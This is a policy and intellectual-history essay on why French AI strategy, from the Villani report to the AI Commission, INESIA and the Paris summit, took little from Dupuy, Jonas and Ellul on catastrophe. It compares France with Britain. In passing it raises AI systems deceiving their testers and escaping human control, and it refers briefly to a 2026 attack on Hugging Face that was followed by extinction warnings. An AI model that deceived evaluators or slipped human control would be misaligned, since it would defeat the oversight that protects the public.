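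The entry for Joep Meindertsma, who founded the international movement PauseAI, still comes close to Dupuy's thinking. Meindertsma puts the risk at 40 per cent and explains that the remaining 60 per cent stands for "we can pause". His estimate therefore depends on what people do about the risk, as Dupuy thinks a prophecy should. Meindertsma reaches this view without Dupuy's concept of projected time. No known text by Pause IA relies on Dupuy, though its members may have read him.

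The safety centre CeSIA takes a more diplomatic approach. In September 2025 it helped launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which scientists and former heads of state urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours they would never allow. The call mentions engineered pandemics and the loss of human control. It names none of the French philosophers of catastrophe, but because it was an international appeal that had to be short, the omission is weak evidence of what CeSIA's staff have read or cited elsewhere.

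The closest exception may be a university lesson. In *Anthropocène et risque existentiel*, Vanderlinden asks students to close their eyes and imagine first that a meteorite destroys the Earth, then that a badly aligned AI has taken power over their lives. The lesson treats AI as an existential risk alongside the human damage to the planet that Dupuy and Jonas wrote about. However, a thought experiment at the start of a class is not an argument that the danger is real.

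## Why French AI policy took so little from this tradition

France has had a national AI strategy since 2018. The official texts behind it treat human extinction as a myth, a film plot or a distant hypothesis, and they show hardly any trace of Dupuy, Ellul, Jonas or Anders. The state has been less dismissive in its actions, signing international declarations on catastrophic AI risk and creating an institute to evaluate powerful models.

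### What the official texts contain

Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, wrote the report that launched the strategy at the request of the prime minister, Édouard Philippe. In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, Villani (2018) complained that leading figures in AI were promoting "the myth of Singularity", the idea that machines will one day surpass human intelligence. He feared dependence instead. He thought that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects and that market forces would not make them independent, so he wanted the state to take a larger role and Europeans to resist every form of determinism. Ellul, by contrast, doubted that any state could steer technology for long.

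Villani's introduction mentions neither the precautionary principle nor any of the philosophers, though he invited two science-fiction writers to contribute short stories. *For a Meaningful AI*, AI for Humanity's online edition of the report, bases the ethics chapters on five principles, the first of which is greater transparency and auditability. One chapter is titled "How Do We Stay in Control?" In the introduction, at least, Villani worried about opaque algorithms in health care, banking and housing, not about machines that resist their makers.

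France's AI strategy had other aims. Its first phase, from 2018 to 2022, strengthened research and dealt with only some of the issues Villani had raised. The second phase aimed mainly to spread AI through the economy, according to the national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025).

In September 2023 the government set up the French Artificial Intelligence Commission under the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive. Its fifteen members included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, and Cédric O, a former digital minister. It also had a law professor and a trade unionist, but no philosopher. The commission's report, *AI* (2024), said that people should be vigilant about AI but not afraid of it. It said that today's AI would not end humanity, and that an AI that could do so was hypothetical and might never materialise.

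They also discussed a spring 2023 declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but their footnote cites the open letter that called for a pause in training large models. The mistake suggests they had not studied the warnings very closely.

The commission did not dismiss the danger altogether. It wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks, and its diagram of risks includes biosecurity and "critical emergent behavior". It also expected machines to overtake people in more and more fields, but gradually, and the bad future it described had manipulated citizens, displaced workers and wealth in a few hands. The chapters on fear, on machines smarter than people and on governance cite none of the French philosophers of catastrophe.

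The commission's priorities are clearer from its budget. The commission proposed spending €27 billion over five years, including €7.7 billion on a European AI chip industry and €15 million, or about one euro in every 1,800 of the total, on evaluating AI systems.

Parliament's technology assessment office (OPECST) came closer to the tradition that November. Its report, *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), has an epigraph that could have come from Ellul, a 1946 sentence by the Catholic novelist Georges Bernanos saying that progress was no longer in man but in technique. OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024) records that when Senator Patrick Chaize presented the report, he added Marie Curie's saying that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood, and said that the rapporteurs would follow her reasoning. His colleague Corinne Narassiguin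 described artificial general intelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, as an uncertain and distant hypothesis.

The printed report discusses existential risk under a heading that refers to "scénarios à la Terminator". A subheading gives the argument that general intelligence is possible but not certain, which makes existential risk less probable still. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. If, for illustration, there were a 30 per cent chance of such an AI and a 20 per cent chance that it would then destroy humanity, the risk would be 6 per cent, which no government would accept from a power station.

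The last text is the statement some sixty countries signed at the Paris summit in February 2025. It calls for AI that is open, inclusive, sustainable and safe, praises the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea for their work on safety, and promises to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. It does not mention extinction or a loss of human control, or invoke precaution. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security.

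### What the state did about catastrophic risk

In November 2023 France signed the declaration of the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. In Seoul the following May, France and other countries agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (Bengio, 2025), the scientific survey that grew out of Bletchley, covers the loss of human control. It lists an advisory panel appointed by thirty governments, including France's, and by the UN, the EU and the OECD.

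On 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit, the government announced a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, INESIA. It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory, and a group of state experts on digital platforms. The general secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Its tasks include analysing systemic risks to national security and testing how reliable AI models are.

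INESIA is the best evidence that the French state took dangerous AI seriously, but it is weak evidence that French philosophy influenced policy. France needed a member in the international network of safety institutes that Britain and the United States had started, and would have needed one even without its philosophers of catastrophe. INESIA's form also fits the position of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, which in 2024 opposed a single French "AI Safety Office" to apply the European AI law because it thought every sector's regulator should learn to deal with AI. INESIA has no separate legal existence and no power to regulate, so its member bodies keep their own roles.

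A little over a year after the report, one speaker admitted that some developments were arriving faster than Parliament's office had imagined, according to a transcript from the Assemblée nationale. All these texts and decisions predate July 2026, so they can't show how ministers judged the attack on Hugging Face, a company three Frenchmen founded in New York, or the warnings of extinction that followed in the autumn.

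### Six possible explanations

Each of the common explanations for this record implies something that we can look for.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| The tradition had no argument about machines escaping control | Officials who consulted it would have found nothing they could use |
| Its living heirs reject the extinction claim | Officials doubt the claim for the critics' reasons, and learned them from the critics |
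| Engineering training, nuclear power and the wish for sovereignty favour building | Fear of falling behind outweighs fear of accidents in speeches and budgets |
| The backlash against precaution made cautious reasoning costly | Officials avoid the word and complain of timidity |
| People associated the tradition with radical ecology and collapse | Officials reject it along with ecological arguments |
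| No organisation carried it into AI policy | Ideas with an organisation behind them did better, whatever their merits |

### The missing argument about machines

Jonas, Anders and Ellul formed their views when computers filled rooms. Dupuy lived to see language models, but AI was never his main concern. In his 2022 essay on slow catastrophe, he mentioned it only in passing, with synthetic biology and nanobiotechnology, as one of the technologies leading to a "post-human" future. He still called a general nuclear war the most terrible threat. His work offered advisers no analysis of how an AI system might deceive its testers.

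This explanation is too strong, though. Dupuy had predicted in the 2000s that engineers would deliberately give up control of what they built, and Ellul had explained why people would keep removing themselves from technical processes. Neither man described a machine with a harmful goal, but officials could have used more of both men's work than they did.

Jonas's ban on wagering the whole of humanity also needs no theory of machines, since it applies to any technology that could be used for such a wager. The commission considered the existential threat hypothetical and concluded that it could not be the "alpha and omega" of French policy. A follower of Jonas would have asked how much evidence it takes before a hypothetical threat of that size should change a policy. A gap in the literature on AI therefore can't explain why officials ignored Jonas's ban, though it may explain why they did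 not cite Dupuy on deception.

### The heirs' scepticism

Most of today's French critics of technology think that talk of extinction serves the AI companies, so a minister who consulted them would have come away more sceptical of such talk. The same is partly true of Dupuy. He presented existential risk to the readers of the *Annales des Mines* as an invention of Nick Bostrom, whom he called the appointed philosopher of transhumanism, the movement that wants people to outgrow their biological limits. In Dupuy's account, humanity could die out before it frees itself from its present condition, or it could survive and never free itself. Transhumanists consider the second outcome as fatal as the first.

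Narassiguin made a similar connection in 2024, when she told parliament's office that people who fear an existential risk often favour transhumanist solutions, such as Elon Musk's plan to merge people with machines, and that such solutions denied human nature. In the printed report's table of contents, Sabatou and colleagues give the pessimists two alternatives, a moratorium or transhumanism. In her summary, she mentioned only transhumanism, which made the pessimists' fear easier to dismiss.

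A person can worry about extinction, the first half of Bostrom's definition, without accepting the rest. Someone who wants human beings to remain as they are has good reason to fear their extinction, and Pause IA calls for a pause without asking anyone to merge with machines. Dupuy's suspicion of the concept is understandable, but it gave an engineer who read him a reason to ignore the danger along with the doctrine.

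Other concerns of the critics did reach parliament. The 2024 report has sections on the danger that AI will make people think alike, which is close to Anne Alombert's fear of a more uniform culture, and on the attention span of a "civilisation of goldfish". Parliamentarians were willing to discuss what AI does to minds. This fits the explanation well, because the critics' view of extinction could hardly have mattered if parliamentarians had listened to no cultural critics.

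The dates fit less well, since Villani called the Singularity a myth in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT drew most of these critics into the argument. Officials also had a source of doubt much closer to them. LeCun sat on the commission, and Narassiguin cited him as someone who thought that AI had no common sense and no real autonomy. Luc Julia, another member, had published a book called *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("artificial intelligence does not exist"), and the same words appear as a heading in parliament's report. The philosophers probably did not teach officials to doubt, but they did leave the minority who believed in the danger without an ally who had an established reputation in France.

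### A state that prefers to build

The historian Gabrielle Hecht showed in *The Radiance of France* (1998) how engineers after the Second World War tied nuclear technology to the recovery of national greatness. She used the word "technopolitics" for designing technology to carry out political aims. The atomic energy commission, for example, built its first large reactors at Marcoule to a design that produced plutonium, which gave France the means to make a bomb before any government had openly decided to have one. The national electricity company preferred reactors that would show what a public service could do. The two bodies disagreed about much, but both assumed that France had to master the technology itself.

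Official texts on AI contain the same assumption. The commission warned that France had to meet the challenge "or risk losing control of our future", meaning France's control over its own economy rather than human control over machines. It foresaw a "historic downgrade" and called the situation a race against time. National decline thus took the place that catastrophe has in Dupuy's method, though the commission doesn't cite him and politicians can arrive at this way of arguing on their own. French officials accepted the fear of decline but called the risk of extinction a fantasy. Pajot (2024), in a study for the foreign policy institute Ifri, listed both among the narratives that shape AI and the first attempts to regulate it.

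The government's structure and policies also suggest that it treated AI largely as an industrial matter. In March 2025 the minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, worked under the minister for the economy, finance and "industrial and digital sovereignty", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025). A month earlier President Macron had offered France's nuclear electricity to data-centre builders with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy had asked the EU to rely on codes of conduct instead of binding rules for large general models. Mistral was then seven months old, and both its adviser Cédric O and its head, Mensch, sat on the government's commission.

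Hecht's account leaves out how the state dealt with people who opposed its reactors, which the sociologist Sezin Topçu studied in *La France nucléaire* (2013). In the 1970s the state relied mostly on secrecy and the police. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, when citizens' groups began to measure radioactivity themselves, it turned more to openness, consultation and shared expertise. Critics gained a place in the discussion, but they could seldom change the decision to build.

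The commission's treatment of public opinion follows this later pattern. It cited a poll in which 68 per cent of French respondents favoured a pause in AI development, but it did not weigh the case for one. It proposed public debates, "AI cafés" and a competition for good uses of AI, and it gave the risk of "mass rejection" as a reason for making AI serve citizens and workers. Its first recommendation was to help the public make the technology its own.

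There is plenty of evidence that the French state wanted to build, but it is less clear why this should have made it indifferent to accidents. The nuclear industry employs thousands of people to imagine how a reactor could fail, and a government used to supervising them might have been quick to demand the same for AI. Engineering training doesn't explain the indifference either, since Dupuy's own training was thoroughly orthodox and many of the people who fear AI most are engineers. The wish for sovereignty explains why French officials spoke so much about chips and investment, but they could have wanted both French models and strict safety rules.

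### The cost of sounding cautious

Critics had spent fifteen years blaming precaution for slow growth, so an adviser in 2024 had some reason to avoid the word. As one would expect, the commission's report gave "our collective aversion to risk" as one cause of France's weakness in innovation, and said that the response to AI's risks must be proportionate and must not deprive people of the benefits. Macron, who received the report as president, had been a deputy rapporteur of the 2008 commission that had recommended repealing Article 5.

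The AI commission kept part of the precautionary principle without naming it, recommending both the risk assessment and the proportionate measures that Article 5 requires. Olivier Godard might have approved of the method but found fifteen million euros too little to carry it out.

To support its view of fear, the commission recalled that people had once expected the speed of trains to blind passengers, and that by 1900 they were afraid of being electrocuted in the street. It conceded that trains had caused serious accidents that the authorities had to respond to. In this account, a new technology frightens people, the authorities deal with the fears that are justified, and everyone benefits.

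The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz challenged this kind of story in *L'Apocalypse joyeuse* (2012). He studied vaccination, gas lighting, steam engines and chemical factories in the nineteenth century, and found that people understood many of the dangers well. They went ahead because experts and governments found ways to overcome their objections, a process he calls "disinhibition". Under the old regime, for instance, the police could close a workshop whose fumes bothered the neighbourhood. An 1810 decree required dangerous factories to obtain official permission, but this safety rule also helped to protect them, because neighbours of a licensed factory could usually hope for compensation but not closure.

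Fressoz was not writing about AI, but his argument fits one of the commission's reasons for wanting better tests. The commission wrote that without standards for evaluating AI systems, many markets could remain closed to them. This motive is reasonable, since the same test can protect patients from a bad diagnostic program and help a manufacturer sell a good one. It also means that a French evaluation programme is not always a sign of fear.

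The main objection to the backlash explanation is that the British government liked precaution as an economic doctrine no more than the French did, yet still took up existential AI risk. In March 2023 it published a white paper whose title promised a "pro-innovation approach" to AI regulation, and within months it was organising a summit on the most extreme risks. The French documents also don't mention any official who wanted to cite Jonas but decided against it because of the likely reaction. The backlash may have affected the tone of French policy more than its content.

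### Ecology and the oil lamp

In September 2020 about seventy left-wing and green politicians asked for a moratorium on 5G mobile networks. Macron told an audience of digital entrepreneurs that he did not believe in going back to the oil lamp or in the "Amish model". Anyone who proposed pausing AI a few years later could expect a similar dismissal.

The insult has many precedents. In *Technocritiques* (2014), the historian François Jarrige traces French opposition to machines from the craftsmen of the early industrial age to the campaigns against genetically modified crops. Many opponents objected to particular machines, or to the people who controlled them, and had thought carefully about alternatives, but their adversaries repeatedly called them enemies of progress in general. Such a label lets a minister dismiss critics without finding out how Ellul's views differ from those of a collapsologist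 or a safety researcher.

Dupuy might have suffered from being confused with the collapsologists, since he had adopted the word *catastrophisme* for his own position. But the engineers could have learned the difference from the *Annales des Mines*, which printed his attack on the collapsologists in 2020 and published him again in 2022.

Officials did discuss ecology when they wrote about AI. Villani made it one of his four strategic sectors and devoted a part of his report to a greener economy. The commission's report had a chapter on whether AI threatens the planet. Chaize told his colleagues that AI would have to become frugal, and the Paris statement has the planet in its title. An association with ecology was therefore not enough to disqualify an idea. Officials welcomed ecological arguments for more efficient machines but rejected arguments for fewer machines. That distinction reflects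 the wish to build, so the association with radical ecology adds little as a separate cause.

### Britain and the missing organisation

Britain changed its policy quickly in 2023. In April Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for a slower race towards "God-like AI". In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By June he had announced a safety summit and put Hogarth in charge of a new task force with £100 million. In November, at the summit at Bletchley Park, the task force became the AI Safety Institute, the first of its kind.

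During those eight months, chatbots improved dramatically, several famous scientists issued warnings, and people who already believed in the danger had enough access to Downing Street to suggest what to do. No new philosophy appeared in Britain in that time. Some of these people had worked at or around the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, or the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Martin Rees and two others had set up at Cambridge in 2012. Wealthy donors paid for research posts and policy groups, and DeepMind had its headquarters in London. A minister who asked for help could find a researcher to explain the problem, an adviser to draft the policy and an engineer to run the tests.

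Britain took existential AI risk seriously without a tradition like the one from Anders to Dupuy, so such a tradition evidently isn't necessary. But Britain did have philosophers of extinction, so the comparison doesn't prove that philosophy is useless. Bostrom's work had the advantage of being about AI and having an institute to support it. It also described risk in terms of probabilities and costs, which finance ministry economists already used and Dupuy had gone to great lengths to reject.

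British ministers also had their own interests. After leaving the EU, the country was looking for an international role, and a summit on AI safety gave it one. The institute survived as interest in extinction declined, but in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it more towards crime and national security.

The French commission observed that talk of existential risk had prevailed at the British summit, while France had promoted a view that also stressed the benefits of AI. It thought this view could attract other countries. The French position was therefore partly a deliberate contrast with Britain's, which gave French diplomats a reason to keep extinction off the agenda in Paris.

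If organisations matter this much, ideas backed by one should have done better in France too, and some did. The AI commission proposed an international fund for AI in the public interest. At the Paris summit, a foundation called Current AI started work for much the same purpose, with initial commitments of $400 million. Its founder, Martin Tisné, had been a member of the commission. Bouverot, who had co-chaired it, became the president's special envoy for the summit. Parliament's office heard both chairs in the month their report came out (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). The office also prepared for the summit, and Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin made eighteen recommendations, five of them for France to support there.

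In January 2024 the Institut Montaigne, a think tank with good connections in business and government, also argued for a public body to deal with AI, in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*. The AI commission came out against a single authority two months later, but the government created INESIA within a year. This doesn't show that the proposal led to INESIA, since France's international commitments would explain it equally well. But it does show that a French organisation could argue for state oversight of AI without looking ridiculous.

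Nobody did the same for Dupuy. The centre he founded at Polytechnique did research and did not draft laws, and CeSIA and Pause IA, which did lobby on AI, drew on other sources. It would have taken a lot of work to turn his theory of projected time into a rule that a civil servant could apply. To give an invented example, the rule might require an AI company, before it releases a model, to imagine that a year has passed and the model has caused an accident. The company would have to describe the accident, trace it back to decisions it is making now, and say which of those decisions it had changed.

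French AI policy could have drawn on Dupuy's philosophy, because his 2004 report on nanotechnology had already turned it into a recommendation to the state. A government body commissioned that report, and he wrote it to a deadline with a co-author who knew the administration. He reached readers on AI through the *Annales des Mines*, but had no comparable assignment.

Dupuy belonged to the engineering elite, so it is hard to accept lack of access as the explanation. His access may even have drawn attention away from a danger he might have helped to publicise, since an engineer who read his 2022 essay would have learned that existential risk was a transhumanist idea.

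### Stated reasons and inferred causes

The commission's own writing documents three causes. It set extinction aside as hypothetical, it wanted French and European AI because it feared dependence on American companies, and it opposed a single safety office because it wanted every regulator to have expertise. These stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the budget supports the second, and INESIA's structure is consistent with the third.

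The other causes are inferences, some better supported than others. The lack of an organisation is the best supported, because the evidence includes a comparison with another country and proposals that succeeded in France itself. It also explains why Dupuy's ideas did not reach the state's AI policy even though he had access to the state. The heirs' scepticism comes next, since officials shared some of it, though they could have got it from LeCun. The backlash against precaution fits the commission's vocabulary, but no document shows that it changed a decision. Radical ecology and the lack of an argument about machines explain the least.

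Even a well-funded Dupuy institute might not have changed French policy. In 2023 its director would have faced a commission that included the head of Mistral and one of the world's best-known sceptics of existential risk, and that had instructions to put France at the forefront of AI. The commission might have given his ideas a paragraph in its report. In Britain, believers in existential risk offered the prime minister something he wanted, a summit that only his country was prepared to hold. In France, evaluation made more progress than any other part of AI safety. It also served the wish for independence, because a state that can test a foreign model doesn't have to rely on an American company's claims about it.

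The attack on Hugging Face could help distinguish some of these causes. If French officials neglected loss of control mainly because they thought it hypothetical, an actual case should have made them more willing to consider strict rules. If they cared more about sovereignty, they could instead conclude that France had been unwise to rely on OpenAI and should build its own models faster.
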